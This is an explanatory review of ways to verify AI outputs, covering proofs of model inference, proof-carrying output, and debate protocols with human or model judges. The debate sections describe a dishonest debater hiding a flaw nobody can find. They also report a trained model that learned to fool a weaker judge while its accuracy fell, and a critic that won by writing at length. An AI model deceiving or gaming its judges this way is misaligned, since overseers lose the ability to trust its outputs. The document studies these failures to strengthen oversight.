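Because floating-point results can vary with the hardware, there may be no single output to prove. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On one collection of text, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof covers the whole-number version, so the company has to serve that version. Sable's proofs also reveal a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a closed model. Solberg describes a system from Anthropic, FlashProve, that hides the weights. By default, each of its proofs covers only one token.

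If the committed model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the proof will still be valid. But the proof can protect other guarantees, such as a measured error rate, by showing the customer that the company hasn't switched to a compressed version of the model.

### Proof-carrying output

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes proving that an output follows a published rule, regardless of which model produced it. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a program can evaluate for any input x and output y. The AI system returns y with a proof that φ(x, y) holds, and independent software checks the proof.

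Before acting on the output, the user records a cryptographic commitment in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment covers the question, the rule, the output, the proof, the checker's version and the time. It keeps these hidden until an audit, but prevents the user from later swapping the proof or denying having relied on it. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendation systems.

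For a simple tax rule, an auditor could just repeat the calculation, so the record adds more than the proof. Avni and colleagues present the record as their main contribution. Their scheme does not cover free-form prose, the correctness of the rule, or the authenticity of inputs such as the declared income.

### Debate before a human judge

Many questions depend on human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is acceptable. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI models argue opposite sides before a human judge. They proved that, with ideal debaters, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE.

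A single prover can do that for formal computations. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the second debater matters because the debate result extends to computations that consult a human, while Shamir's result does not. In the sumcheck example, the verifier replaced "true" and "false" with 5 and 7. This works for a formula, but a person can't judge a clause whose truth value is 5.

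Debate instead narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent says that a particular function returns a wrong value. The model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one call to a library. The model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the software uses a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the software uses.

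Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little a judge needs to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step of a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step that doesn't follow. For a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify Bob's step and 3 more for its two inputs and its result. Randomness is essential with one prover but brings no benefit to debate in the cases that matter most here, because an opponent who wants to win searches for the faulty step.

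This works only if Bob can find the error. The original theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes that assumption with protocols in which the honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem. The number of human judgments stays constant, so a person might read only a few sentences of a contract, however long it is. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument, including every detail a judge might ask about.

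### Flaws that neither side can find

If the debaters instead reveal only the parts under dispute, a dishonest one can use an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. Both debaters know from a quick test that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. Each time he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten more, so he would have to guess right about 300 times in a row to find the factor. Researchers saw such arguments arise in earlier experiments with debate, without anyone designing them.

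In the prover-estimator protocol, Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. He can say that each range has a 10% chance of containing the factor, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice gains only if she can pick a range and be right, on average, about whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she picks a range at random and says "too high", she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so she gains nothing overall. The debate continues on the range she picks, and a human judgment settles the last round.

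Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always match Alice with comparable effort, finding estimates good enough to keep her from gaining much. The bound on his effort includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so each round must contain only a few claims.

An honest Alice can win under two further conditions. She has to know the answer to every claim she might have to defend, and her argument has to be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each claim has a small probability ε of being overturned, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. The method saves the most work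 when ρ is much smaller than q, the number of claims. An argument that depends on every one of its claims has ρ = q, and most mathematical proofs are of this kind.

When an argument isn't stable, the protocol tends to reject it even if it is correct. The guarantee against false arguments holds without either condition, but it limits Alice's *average* reward over many questions. It therefore supports using debate to train models to answer correctly, but doesn't certify the answer from any one debate. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, now coauthors, found and fixed the error.

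Chen and colleagues need only one prover under a similar condition. Other researchers had shown that this is impossible in general, since a result may depend on every human judgment along the way, and the verifier would then have to check them all. But if changing 1% of the judgments could never alter the result, a lying prover would have to falsify more than 1% of them, and 300 random checks would miss every false one less than 5% of the time. The prover also has to show that it combined the judgments correctly. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a contract in which every passage has to be right. A contract that one bad clause could ruin doesn't meet their condition, although they suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people, could make many tasks meet it.

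### Experiments with judges

In early experiments, debate helped mainly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The benefit was smaller or absent when the judge had the same information. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), every type of judge did better after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and two model judges without special instructions did about as well.

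Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings, mostly because the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tended to repeat its view without checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement.

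In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. The gain is statistically significant, but guessing would give 50%. Results for weaker models were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

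Debate may be more useful in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. When a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which can prevent a critic from fully explaining a real error.

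### What the theorems assume about the judge

Zhang and colleagues point out that classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly. Debate theory is less strict, and doubly efficient debate allows a judge's answers to vary at random. But in a theorem about human judgments, the standard of truth is those judgments. The theorem shows that a short debate can reach the same conclusion as a much longer series of judgments would, so if people make the same mistake every time, the debate can reproduce it.

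Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that such systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that a varied panel of judges might reduce the problem. In their experiment, a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the methods they tested for combining model judges helped significantly.

The theorems also apply only to questions that break down into steps the judge can settle. The dispute about the software library ended with a version number that anyone could look up. In a debate about whether a summary is fair, a critic can point to a fact the summary leaves out, and the judge can quickly confirm that the source contains it. But the judge must still decide whether the omission is unfair, and careful judges may disagree about that however long the debate goes on.
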